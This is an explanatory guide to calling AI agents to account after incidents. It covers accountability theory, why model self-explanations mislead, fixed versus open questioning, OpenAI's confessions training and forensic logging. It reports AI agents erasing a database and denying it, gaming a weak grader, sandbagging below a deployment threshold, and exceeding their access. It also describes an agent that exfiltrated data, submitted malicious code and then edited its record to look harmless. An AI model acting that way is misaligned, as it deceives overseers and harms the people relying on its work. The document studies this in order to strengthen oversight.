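# Accountability questions for AI actions: how to ask what happened, why, who is responsible, what was assumed and what could have differed

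## What it means to call an AI system's action to account

Accountability questions are the questions a reviewer asks after an AI system has done something that needs explaining, such as deleting a database, rejecting an insurance claim or sending a private message to the wrong person. The reviewer may be a manager, an auditor, a regulator or a court. Five questions cover most of the ground:

1. What happened? This asks for the events and their effects, in order.
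2. Why? This asks for the causes of the action, from the instruction the system received to the tendencies it picked up in training.
3. Who is responsible? This asks which people and organisations must answer for the action, and for which part of it.
4. What was assumed? This asks what the system, or the people around it, took for granted without checking.
5. What could have differed? This asks which change to the instructions, tools, safeguards or model would have led to another result.

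The five questions combine elements of accountability theory, accident investigation and the auditing of AI systems, and do not come from a single author. In 2015 the political scientist Johan Olsen described something close to part of the set. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes his sentence, which says that accountability involves establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, and assessing both the conduct and the reasons given for it. The sentence does not list assumptions and alternatives separately, but a reviewer who wants to prevent a repetition will need to examine both.

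An invented case introduces the vocabulary. A clinic manages its appointments with an agent, an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. The manager types that Dr Lind is away on Tuesday and asks the agent to clear the diary. The agent sends the calendar program a request, known as a tool call, for Tuesday's appointments and receives a list of fourteen. The model then writes a few lines of working text, called its chain of thought, saying that "away on Tuesday" means the whole day and that patients ought to hear soon. Two more tool calls cancel the fourteen appointments and send fourteen text messages. But Dr Lind was away only for the morning, so eight afternoon patients stayed at home unnecessarily. When the manager asks the next day why the agent cleared the afternoon too, the model replies that a partial cancellation might have confused people.

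The transcript is the stored record of such a run. In a January 2026 engineering guide, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, includes outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results in the transcript. It distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an agent may finish by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Operators, the organisations that deploy a model, often have such records without having asked for them. OpenAI's *Tracing*, a documentation page for agent developers, describes a display of each step's inputs, outputs, duration and status that is on by default for new sessions.

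### Actor, reviewer and consequences

"Accountability" is also used as a general term of political praise. Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that in this use it "resembles a dustbin filled with good intentions". He wanted a definition narrow enough to establish whether a given official or agency was accountable. Under his definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which here is the reviewer. The forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the judgement may have consequences for the actor.

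The clinic's case meets every part of the definition if a health regulator can demand an explanation, question the clinic about it and order a change. Posting the transcript on the clinic's website would provide transparency, but no particular body would have the job of scrutinising it. A statement of regret to the local paper would explain something, but nobody could question it.

Scholars have argued most about whether accountability requires consequences. Some think reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. His definition nevertheless says "consequences" rather than "sanctions", partly to include ombudsmen, many of whom cannot punish anyone but can be very effective in getting redress. The reviewer does not have to impose the consequence directly.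 For example, an audit office exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Outside researchers who examine an AI incident are often in a similar position, because they can publish their findings but do little else.

Schillemans (2008), in *Accountability in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, a study of how Dutch public agencies answer to clients, boards and peers, divides the process into three phases and credits the scheme to Bovens and Richard Mulgan. In the information phase, the actor reports on its conduct. In the debating phase, the reviewer asks for more information and the actor answers and defends its conduct. In the judgement phase, the reviewer reaches a conclusion and decides what should follow, from formal disapproval to closing the organisation.

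"What happened?" belongs to the information phase. "Why?" also starts there, since Bovens expects explanations to accompany the data after a failure, but the reviewer can only test those explanations in debate. Assumptions come out almost entirely in debate, because people rarely report an assumption they did not notice making. Questions about what could have differed also belong in debate, where Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, put "what-if" questions alongside "why" questions. The reviewer needs a provisional answer to "Who is responsible?" at the start, to know whom to ask, but the final answer is part of the judgement.

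Cranefield and Oren, two computer scientists, illustrate the debate with a fictional earthquake. A supply robot reaches the wounded hours late, and the human operator asks it for an account. It sends its route plan. The operator asks why it didn't take the direct road, and it answers that a rescue robot was blocking it. Asked about the further delay, it reports an obstacle that was not on the map. The operator then asks why it didn't request a new mapping flight first. It answers that its rules allowed that only when the map was at least a day old, and this one was two hours old. The follow-up questions have revealed an assumption (a two-hour-old map is good enough after an earthquake) and an alternative (a limit of one hour), neither of which was in the route plan. The operator changes the rule for every robot.

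### The checked record and the justifying story

The word "account" has long meant both a count and a story, and a reviewer of AI systems has to distinguish the two. Bovens, Schillemans and Goodin (2014), in *Public Accountability*, find both meanings in bookkeeping, where people count things that matter and then tell a story about the count. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to declare what they possessed, and royal agents assessed and listed it in the Domesday Books. This kind of account is a record that someone else can check, if necessary by counting the livestock again.

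The other kind of account is meant to persuade. Cranefield and Oren, citing Patricia Day and Rudolf Klein, describe how elected officials in ancient Athens had to defend their conduct before the assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence. Citizens could disagree about what counted as a good defence, so an audit couldn't settle the matter. Sociologists later studied how people defend their conduct in everyday life. In *Cooperative Accounts*, Poulson, Carter and Crowley (2017) draw on a 1968 paper by Marvin Scott and Stanford Lyman that divides such statements into excuses, which play down the speaker's responsibility, and justifications, which accept responsibility but deny that the act was bad. The clinic model's remark about confusing people is a justification, unlike the calendar's log of fourteen cancellations, which is a record.

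There is a fairly good explanation of why language models produce justifications so easily. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines the internal computation of one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. One process estimated the rough size of the sum while another, running in parallel, worked out the last digit exactly. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. The example shows that a model can give a fluent, conventional explanation that is wrong about how it reached its own answer. How often this happens is still unknown, because the example covers one small model and one easy sum, and the method captured only a fraction of the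 computation.

The same thing can happen when a model explains its conduct, since the writing that models learn from is full of people explaining themselves. Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You?* recounts how a coding agent from the software company Replit erased a live database during a test project and then denied it. Anyone with access to the database could check that denial, but a false account of motives is harder to catch because there may be no log to check it against.

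A reviewer can make an AI system's explanation less reliable by suggesting an answer. Poulson and colleagues describe game wardens in Virginia who suggested excuses to offenders. One warden told a hunter with an untagged deer that the first thing to "remember" was the tag, and the hunter then said the tag had not come to mind until the wardens appeared. Similarly, in Anthropic's tests, when Claude was given a hint about the answer to a hard problem, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to the hint. A clinic manager who asks an agent whether it was trying to avoid confusion may well get a yes, even if that wasn't the reason.

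### Who can answer

Answers can come from four sources, which are the model, the records, the operator and the developer that built the model. Often more people are involved than the operator and the developer. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, distinguishes the model's provider, the integrators who build tools and prompts around it, the deployers who put it to use in someone's work, and the overseers. The clinic, for example, may have bought its agent from a software firm that rents the model from another company.

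The model is the easiest to ask. It can summarise a long transcript and point to the line where things went wrong. But a model in a fresh session usually has no record of the earlier run except what someone gives it, and the arithmetic case gives reason to doubt that it can observe its own workings. Chaturvedi and colleagues also point out that the system being inspected may differ from the one that acted, because providers change weights and safety layers after release and deployers change prompts and search material.

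Unedited records are the same no matter who consults them, and they are the best source on which commands ran and what came back. But they contain only what was stored. Cranefield and Oren propose that an agent keep the relevant state of the world at each decision, the options it considered and the results it observed, though they concede that there may be no provably correct choice of what to keep. If Dr Lind's leave hours were in a staff system with no link to the agent, the transcript will not contain them. Somebody also has to explain the records and answer questions about them in a debate.

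The operator knows what the instruction meant, what access the agent had and whether anyone had considered requiring approval for large cancellations. But it often cannot explain the system itself. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, gives the example of Houston's school district, which used a company's secret algorithm to rate teachers and based dismissals and pay rises partly on the ratings. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the algorithm produced the ratings. It took about ten years for the teachers to win in court and for the district to stop using the algorithm.

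The developer knows how it trained and tested the model, and it may be able to run the same version again or examine its internals, but it knows nothing about Dr Lind. Its understanding of its own model is also limited. Anthropic, for example, writes of its models that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". The developer and the operator also each have an interest in blaming the other.

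### Whether the system itself can be accountable

The people in that list can plainly be actors in Bovens's sense. Whether the model can is a matter of dispute.

Kun argues that too often today's AI is not accountable, because those it affects cannot question it, discuss its actions with it or sanction it. Kun's model of working accountability is the Magna Carta of 1215, which let four barons take a complaint to the king and twenty-five barons back it with force. The complaint about questioning fits the Houston software and the bots in Kun's chapter that misrepresent who they are and what they are doing. Taken literally, it fits chatbots badly, since a chatbot will discuss its conduct for as long as anyone likes. The point about sanctions is harder to answer, and Kun treats it as decisive: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." The remedy is to question a responsible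 party and impose penalties that eventually lead to changes in the AI.

Cranefield and Oren want agents to both give accounts and demand them. They argue that an agent designed to avoid penalties will put more effort into the tasks it must answer for, and that being able to give an account lets it point to circumstances outside its control. Most of the consequences in their earthquake story are repairs, such as the new limit on the age of maps. Humans must also answer for their actions. When the operator postpones the drones' maintenance to get more mapping flights and several drones fail, a supervisor finds the operator at fault for not consulting a technician.

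The supply robot in the story can give a sound answer because its rule about maps is written down, and the operator can fix the problem by editing that rule. Language models mostly lack such written rules, so no one can look up why a model took "Tuesday" to mean the whole day. Cranefield and Oren discuss language models chiefly as possible advisers in the process, and identify their tendency to make things up as a research problem.

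It also matters who bears the consequence. A new rule changes the robot but takes nothing away from it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes giving agents something to lose, such as registered capital or bank accounts that shut down when empty. But the paper notes that a sanctioned agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as a failed company reopens under another name. Until someone solves that problem, Kun's argument about sanctions is stronger. *No One to Blame* (2026), which applies Bovens's definition to agents, likewise looks to the developers and users behind the system.

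The model's answers still have some value. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating the system as a "proxy actor", whose stated reasons auditors can study without supposing that it is a person or can bear blame. The researchers trained three small open models on examples that broke norms of fairness, and the reasons the models gave in moral dilemmas shifted from safety towards self-interest. Instructions from the operator could suppress this pattern or bring it out. A stated reason can therefore reflect the training and the prompt, and the people responsible for those can be questioned and penalised. In the clinic's case, the remark about confusing patients is filed as a claim to check, and the clinic and its software supplier receive the letter demanding an explanation.

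## Why fixed questions from outside can do better than open conversation

The clinic's manager asked the agent one question in passing and got one fluent answer. A reviewer could instead require the model to answer every question on a list written beforehand by someone who had no part in the run. The claim is that such a list gets more complete and more checkable answers than a chat about the same action. Answers are more complete if they cover more of what the judgement depends on, including the parts that look bad. They are more checkable if a reader can compare more of their statements with something outside the model, such as a line in the transcript. The claim can hold even if the list doesn't make the model honest or uncover causes the model couldn't otherwise report.

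No published experiment seems to have compared fixed outside questions with open conversation by using both to ask about the same AI actions and checking the answers against known facts. The claim that fixed questions can do better therefore rests on evidence from neighbouring fields, and some of that evidence contradicts it.

### What a fixed list changes

Suppose the list asks the clinic's agent to cite, for each appointment it cancelled, the line in the transcript showing that Dr Lind would be absent. For the six morning appointments, the agent can cite the manager's message. For the eight afternoon ones, it can only cite the same message again, and a reader will see that all eight cancellations depend on one reading of "Tuesday". The manager's chat didn't reveal this, because the remark about confusing people sounded good enough.

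In a conversation, whoever is answering can largely steer what comes up next. Interviewed for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described politicians as skilled at "turning questions into opportunities to answer the question they want to answer". Language models can have the same effect unintentionally. In *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024), philosophers reported that when they objected to a model's response, it avoided the objection and produced a convincing-sounding correction that didn't fix the problem. A tired reviewer may accept this and move on. If the question is on a fixed list, the next reader can still see that the model didn't answer it.

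Fixed questions should also make omissions easier to spot. If a chat never mentions Dr Lind's working hours, nobody can tell whether the model left them out or the manager forgot to ask. A form with a field for them would show a blank. But language models rarely leave a field blank and usually put something plausible in it. The list of questions therefore has to accept "not known" as a proper answer and require a pointer to the record beside each factual statement, so that the reviewer can look for missing pointers.

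Fixed wording also limits the damage from leading remarks, like those of the Virginia game wardens who suggested excuses to hunters. Someone who writes the questions before an incident can't put suspicions about that incident into them. The questions may still be loaded ("Why did you ignore the doctor's hours?"), but other people can read the list and object before anyone uses it, whereas a leading remark an hour into a chat is much harder to catch.

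The wording of a request can affect the answer even when it doesn't suggest one. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) examined English prompts from people seeking advice and found that long prompts containing little information drew shorter, vaguer answers, without clarifying questions. An angry manager's message about what went wrong could easily be such a prompt. However, the finding covers only opening messages, and the researchers used one family of models to measure both the prompts and the answers. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trains models to ask for needed information that the user has left out, so that they are less likely to answer confidently based on an unstated premise. Both papers give reasons to put all the relevant facts in the first request instead of adding them later.

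Finally, fixed questions make incidents easier to compare. If nine managers each chat with the model about a different wrong cancellation, the answers may differ because of the managers. Asking identical questions makes it more likely that the differences come from the incidents. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, must also be identical, because Nguyen and colleagues found that it can change the reasons a model gives.

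### Evidence from people who must justify themselves

Psychologists have long studied whether people think better when they expect to have to justify themselves. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* to work out when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse. Tetlock's summary to Beck was that "[m]ost forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

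Accountability helps only when people know before they decide that they will answer to someone, respect that audience without knowing its views, and don't feel pressed to defend something they have already said or done. It also helps if they believe the audience is well informed and interested in accuracy. If they think the audience has no legitimate business asking, they may assert their views more strongly or stop engaging with the task.

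*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) shows how much the timing matters. Tetlock and his colleagues randomly assigned 325 people to eight conditions and asked them about affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear freeze and the death penalty. Some participants believed their answers were confidential. Others expected to justify their opinions, on tape, to another participant who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and half did so afterwards.

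Trained scorers then rated the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A score of 1 meant that the writer saw only one side of the issue, 3 that the writer saw at least two, and 5 that the writer also connected them. The averages were as follows:

| Audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| None (confidential) | 1.56 | 1.64 |
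| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Among people who had not yet taken a position, those facing an audience whose views they didn't know scored about half a point higher than those with no audience. The reported test statistic implies a gap of roughly 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of experiment. Among people who had already taken a position, the same audience lowered the score by a quarter of a point, or roughly 0.8 standard deviations. Taking a position simplified people's thinking only when they also expected to defend it.

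By contrast, when people knew the views of the person they expected to meet, those who wrote their thoughts first moved their stated opinions towards that person's. On a seven-point scale where higher meant more liberal, they averaged about 5.5 for a liberal audience and 4.4 for a conservative one, compared with 4.8 when they answered to nobody.

This supports part of the case for fixed questions. A neutrally worded list hides what the reviewer hopes to hear, so the person answering has less to conform to. But most reviews happen after the act, and in this experiment accountability at that stage made people's thinking less complex. Tetlock and colleagues also measured complexity rather than accuracy, and did not compare a fixed list with a free discussion.

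The results are more likely to hold for the people in a review than for the model. An engineer who approved the agent's access to the calendar has already taken a position and will probably spend most of the interview defending it. The obvious remedy is to show the engineer the five questions before deployment, while the design is still easy to change. An experiment on people in the 1980s can't show whether a language model works through a problem differently when it doesn't know its audience's views.

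The effects of accountability can also differ at work. *Do the Right Thing* describes a study in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. The clinic's software supplier may be under similar pressure if it answers questions about an incident while its contract is up for renewal.

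### Evidence from job interviews

Research on hiring is further from AI, but it compares the two formats directly. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewers score the answers on the same scale, while in an unstructured one the interviewer asks whatever seems interesting. Researchers correlate the interview ratings with job performance, where 0 means the interview predicts nothing and 1 means it predicts perfectly. *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994) pooled 245 such correlations covering 86,311 people and found that how well an interview predicted performance depended partly on its structure.

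*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides the best recent figures. The average correlation with performance was 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Squaring these values shows that the two formats account for about 18% and 4% of the variation in performance. Structured interviews predicted performance better than every other selection method in the comparison, including intelligence tests and work samples.

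The size of the gap depends on statistical choices. A well-known 1998 summary put the two figures at 0.51 and 0.38, a much smaller difference. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier researchers over-corrected for the fact that employers only see how the people they hired perform. Results also vary a good deal between workplaces. In about one setting in ten, the estimated correlation for structured interviews falls below 0.18, so structured interviews there are no better than the average unstructured one.

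This comparison calls for caution for two reasons. First, interviewers try to predict how someone will perform, while reviewers try to establish what already happened. Second, structured interviews also tend to have better questions, so fixing the questions may not explain all of their advantage. Sackett and colleagues note that the most successful selection methods are specific to the job, and that "tell me about a time when" questions are more effective, on average, than attempts to measure general traits. This is a reason for a reviewer to ask about the fourteen cancellations rather than whether the agent is generally careful.

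### How chatbots answer when users confront them

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user, or to say what the user seems to want, at the expense of accuracy. It comes partly from training, because developers reward models for answers that people prefer, and people often prefer agreement. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) says that models can become overly agreeable when this preference signal is too strong. The philosophers in *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* complained that models told users what they wanted to hear and changed position too easily.

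Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, studied what happens when users confront a chatbot about a mistake. The data came from WildChat, a collection of almost a million logged conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to April 2024. Erdal found 24 exchanges in which a user pursued an obvious error over several messages, and analysed six of them closely.

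In one exchange, a user wanted a link to a laptop maker's driver page and kept getting links that didn't work. When the user complained, the chatbot apologised and suggested that the link might have changed since it last checked, though it had never checked any link. In another exchange about bad links, the user asked whether these were fake websites that the chatbot had made, and it said that they were. The links were wrong, but the idea that the chatbot had meant to deceive came from the user's question. The user apparently believed the answer, and replied with an insult and left.

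A third case comes close to a natural experiment, because the same user asked for corrections in two different ways. The user was getting help with a summary of a Canadian court case about the right to refuse treatment. When the user called a statement incorrect, the chatbot apologised, said the user was right and rewrote the text with new errors. Later the user simply asked for a paragraph to be rewritten without its mention of the family, which was also a mistake. The chatbot rewrote it without apology or explanation. Erdal calls this pattern "performative accountability", in which the model produces excuses and admissions when the user's message treats it as something that owes them, and otherwise just does the task.

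The chatbots did not always agree with users. When one user asked whether the model had hallucinated an asteroid's number, it answered that this was an error in the information and not a hallucination, a distinction that explains very little. Another chatbot rejected a user's correction about the name of a hymn. The wording of a complaint affects the kind of explanation a chatbot gives, and the explanation may be false whether or not it agrees with the user.

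Twenty-four exchanges can't show how often this happens. Erdal found them partly by searching for strings of apologies, which favours this behaviour, and both models are now obsolete. Nobody put a fixed list of questions to the same chatbots, and they might have answered a neutral question about the links with the same story about having checked them. The study is good evidence that a reviewer shouldn't suggest motives, but only weak evidence that a fixed list would have got truthful answers.

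### OpenAI's confessions

The closest thing to structured questioning of an AI system about its own conduct is a training method that OpenAI calls confessions. After the model has answered a user, a system message tells it to write a report on that answer. The report contains:

1. every explicit and implicit instruction, constraint and objective that the answer should have satisfied;
2. an analysis of whether the answer satisfied each one;
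3. any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

During training, a separate reward model scores the report on how complete its list is, how accurate its analysis is and how well it covers uncertainties. This score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated on a task keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for reporting that it cheated.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why they expect models to report honestly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, so cheating is more likely to succeed. Even if a false report would also fool its judge half the time, the model does better by telling the truth, provided that the judge can verify a true admission more than half the time. Verification should be easy, because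 the model only has to point to the trick it used.

A test of the idea used a grader that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, which the grader often accepted. But when the model filled in the report, it admitted that the sentences did not have the required lengths. As training went on, the grader caught fewer of the bad letters, while the share of bad letters that the model confessed to rose to nearly 100%, even though the same weak grader judged the reports.

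For a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained in this way, OpenAI reports an average false-negative probability of 4.4% across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It defines a false negative as a case in which the model breaks its instructions and then doesn't confess. Taken literally, that is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that go unconfessed must be higher. If the model misbehaved in a fifth of the cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations. The model therefore probably confesses to less than 95.6% of what it does wrong.

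A follow-up analysis compared reports from before and after a newer round of training. A second model sorted each report into one of five categories:

- it says that an objective failed because of the bad behaviour;
- it mentions the behaviour somewhere else, without linking it to a failed objective;
- it says the model is unsure whether the behaviour occurred;
- it doesn't mention the behaviour;
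- it denies the behaviour.

When the model had misbehaved, training changed many of its reports from "unsure" to a clear admission that an objective had failed. Training made little difference when the model had done nothing wrong, because most of those reports were already correct.

Results appeared to get worse on one test, which concerned sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). In this test, the model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. Barak and colleagues read the apparent failures and found mostly borderline cases. In these, the model answered "What happened?", one of the five questions, by admitting that it had submitted wrong answers, but it left out "Why?" because it didn't say that it had done so to stay below the threshold.

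These results are encouraging about honesty training, but they are weaker evidence for the format. The model filled in the same kind of report before and after training, so the improvement came from the training. There was also no comparison group of models that discussed their misbehaviour in open conversation. An ordinary deployed model given a similar form won't have had the training that made these answers reliable. The form is still worth copying, because a reader can check the list of objectives against the original instructions to see if one is missing.

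### What a fixed list misses

Research on interviewing witnesses, however, favours asking for an uninterrupted account before asking specific questions, and police interviewers in England and Wales learn to do this. A free account usually contains fewer details than the answers to a long list of questions, but a larger share of its details are correct. Specific questions also reveal what the interviewer already believes, which a witness may absorb and later report as a memory.

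A model in a fresh session has no memory of the event for a question to distort, so this part of the argument doesn't fully apply. But a question can still give information away. Asking "Did you check Dr Lind's hours?" reveals that the hours matter, and every later answer may take account of them. A free account also shows what the model includes without help, and it may include something that nobody had thought to put on the list.

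Barak and colleagues at OpenAI concede that a model might give honest answers to the questions they ask, "but not to questions we did not know to ask for". They think the chain of thought is better at revealing surprises because it has no set structure. They also tested a monitor, a second model that looked for signs of a particular influence, such as a planted hint. In many cases, it did worse when given the confession than when given the chain of thought. The researchers note that these tests were a poor match for a report about rule-breaking, but a reviewer who asks "Why?" wants to know what influenced the action.

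Fixed questions can also miss honest mistakes. According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from real confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its error. For example, if the clinic's agent took "Tuesday" to mean the whole day and saw no ambiguity, it would list "clear Tuesday's appointments" as an objective and sincerely report that it had complied. Only the field for ambiguities might catch the problem, and only if filling it in made the agent reconsider the word.

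Fixed lists also become less useful the more they are used. In 2007 the US intelligence community adopted standards, similar to a question list, that require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty and separate evidence from assumptions. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) sets out the arguments for and against judging analysts this way. Supporters say it is fairer than blaming people for outcomes they couldn't control. Critics warn that such checks can become a bureaucratic ritual in which analysts focus on looking rigorous. Something similar could happen if a developer trained its models on a published set of review questions and rewarded answers that satisfied reviewers. The answers would be complete and well written but less informative. This is a good reason to check some of them against the records every time,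 even when they look fine.

Fixed questions seem like the better basis for a review, mainly because other people can inspect and repeat them. The hiring research supports this format, and the chatbot exchanges show how easily a free-form complaint can produce a false account. But nothing here suggests that a reviewer should ask only fixed questions.

### An order of questioning

The following order keeps the benefits of a free account without letting it contaminate the fixed answers.

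1. Before deployment, give the operator and the developer the five questions and tell them that they will have to answer them after an incident. Don't tell them which answers would please you.
2. After an incident, save the records before anyone questions the model.
3. Open a copy of the original session if one exists, or else a new session containing the full transcript. Ask once, in neutral words, for an account of the run from the first instruction to the last action, including anything that was unclear. Don't reply to it.
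4. Open a second copy and put the five questions in their fixed wording. Require a pointer to the record for every factual statement and accept "not known". Using a separate copy matters because the model would otherwise see its free account and might simply repeat it. Ask the same questions in several more copies, since a reason that changes from one copy to the next is poor evidence of why the agent acted.
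5. Compare the free account with the fixed answers, and both with the records. If the free account raises something that no question covered, add a question to the list for future reviews.
6. Only now hold an open conversation to follow up on gaps and contradictions. One way to do this is to derive the questions from the model's own argument, as Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, do. Save every message and label these answers separately, because the reviewer's remarks may have influenced them.
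7. Put the same five questions to the operator and the developer, in writing and separately.

At the clinic, the agent might mention in its free account that patients ought to hear soon, as it did in its chain of thought. None of the five fixed questions covers urgency, so the agent could easily leave this out of its answers to them. In the open conversation, the reviewer can raise it by asking what determined when the messages went out, without suggesting that the agent was in a rush.

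## Securing the records and establishing what happened

Some records may be gone within a day, while a reviewer can still question the model a month later. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines what the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw leaves behind on the computer it runs on. When OpenClaw starts, it deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours, so an owner who restarts it to ask what went wrong may delete logs that would help explain the problem.

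The safest order is to decide whether the event needs a review, settle which action and period the review covers, copy the records, build a timeline, and only then ask about reasons. Gruber and Hilgert follow the same order, first reconstructing what the agent did "without yet attempting to explain why".

### Deciding what to review

Some reviews start with a security alert. On 28 July 2026, security monitoring at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a public software project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff stopped every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert.

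Many failures set off no alarm. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studied 22 silent failures in one working agent system and found that a person reading the system's output caught roughly 70% of them. Reports can also come from outside, long after the event. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* (Goli, 2026) cites an OpenAI agent that got into non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June. The agency concerned, Services Australia, heard about it on 10 September, twelve weeks later, when a log kept for only 24 hours would no longer exist.

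An operator should write down what will trigger a review before an incident happens, because afterwards somebody will usually have a reason to call it minor. Sensible triggers include a complaint about an agent's action, an action outside the agent's permissions, an attempt to hide an action, and an output that nobody can trace to a source. Not every case needs a full investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that had documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results, wants companies to track all such incidents and investigate the worst in depth. The clinic could record every complaint in a register and open a full review when an agent's mistake affects more than five patients.

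The reviewer then writes down one action and one period. For the clinic, the action is the cancellation of fourteen appointments. The period should start before the manager's message, so that it includes recent changes to the agent's settings, and end after the last patient was affected. Fixing the dates in advance keeps the reviewer from shifting the focus to whatever is easy to find. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) fixed its dates in this way.

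An investigation with a narrow scope can miss a wider problem, so the plan should include the search for similar cases as a separate step. AISI started with one run, then reviewed all 122 runs of the same exercise, with automated scans and by hand. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs and is now auditing past evaluations too.

### What to copy first

Investigators of ordinary computers collect the shortest-lived evidence first. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes a similar order for AI systems. The working memory of the chips comes first, but it may last only until the next request and is almost impossible to recover. The assembled context comes next. It is everything the model was given as input when it acted: the system prompt, the conversation and any retrieved documents. It usually disappears when the request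 ends unless someone stored it. Network traffic and the computer's main memory follow, then the logs, the document stores that the agent searches, and the agent's own saved traces and memory. The model's weights and training data come at the end because they last longest.

The people who notice the harm can seldom reach the long-lived evidence. The clinic has the manager's messages and the calendar's log. Its supplier may have the transcript and the system prompt, and only the developer has the weights. On the first day, the clinic should therefore copy what it holds and ask the supplier and the developer in writing to keep the rest. The developer may otherwise update or retire the model before anyone examines it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want providers to issue a verifiable, timestamped statement of which model version and configuration produced a given behaviour, but no such system is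 in general use. For now, the clinic can only note the version name that the service reported.

If the agent is still doing harm, investigators should stop it before copying anything. They also have to cut off its access to the evidence. In the AISI case, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone publicly challenged the malicious code. Web pages, shared files and messages that an agent can still change should therefore be among the first records copied.

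For each copy, the reviewer computes a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and records who made the copy and when. A custody log lists everyone who later handles the copy. The reviewer works from duplicates and leaves the first copy untouched.

### What the log must contain

No amount of care afterwards can restore something that the system never recorded. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, group what investigators need into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. To answer "What happened?", a reviewer needs at least the following:

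- Instructions: the user's messages, the system prompt, and the documents, web pages and messages from other agents that the agent read before acting.
- Model version: the exact version and its settings, including any change during the session.
- Tool calls and results: the full request, what came back, any error, and an identifier that links the two.
- Permissions: the tools and data that the agent could use at that moment, and the account it used.
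- Approvals: who allowed the action, under which rule, and any earlier request that was refused.
- Timestamps: the time of each event, with the time zone and the clock it came from.

Permissions are easy to overlook because most organisations have a policy about them. Goli points out that a policy of minimal access doesn't prove that a particular agent had minimal access when it acted. OpenClaw doesn't explicitly log which capabilities were available, so Gruber and Hilgert had to look for indirect traces, such as lists of tools in the short-lived runtime logs.

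Even organisations that keep all of this may keep it in too many places. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank has to find out which version of the model was live, which prompt template it used and who approved the release. The answers may be spread across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. The ability to record events automatically is also becoming a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which applies in stages.

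### Five conditions for an auditable agent

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, ask what must be true of an agent system before anyone can reach a defensible verdict about it. They name five conditions:

1. Action recoverability. The record shows every action that matters, in enough detail to reconstruct it. A log that notes a database query but omits its arguments and the returned data fails this condition.
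2. Lifecycle coverage. The record includes retries, refusals, approvals and handovers. Suppose an agent sends a customer an email. If the log omits that a safeguard blocked its first version, nobody can tell a routine message from a way around the safeguard.
3. Policy checkability. The record contains what a reviewer needs to decide whether the agent kept a given rule.
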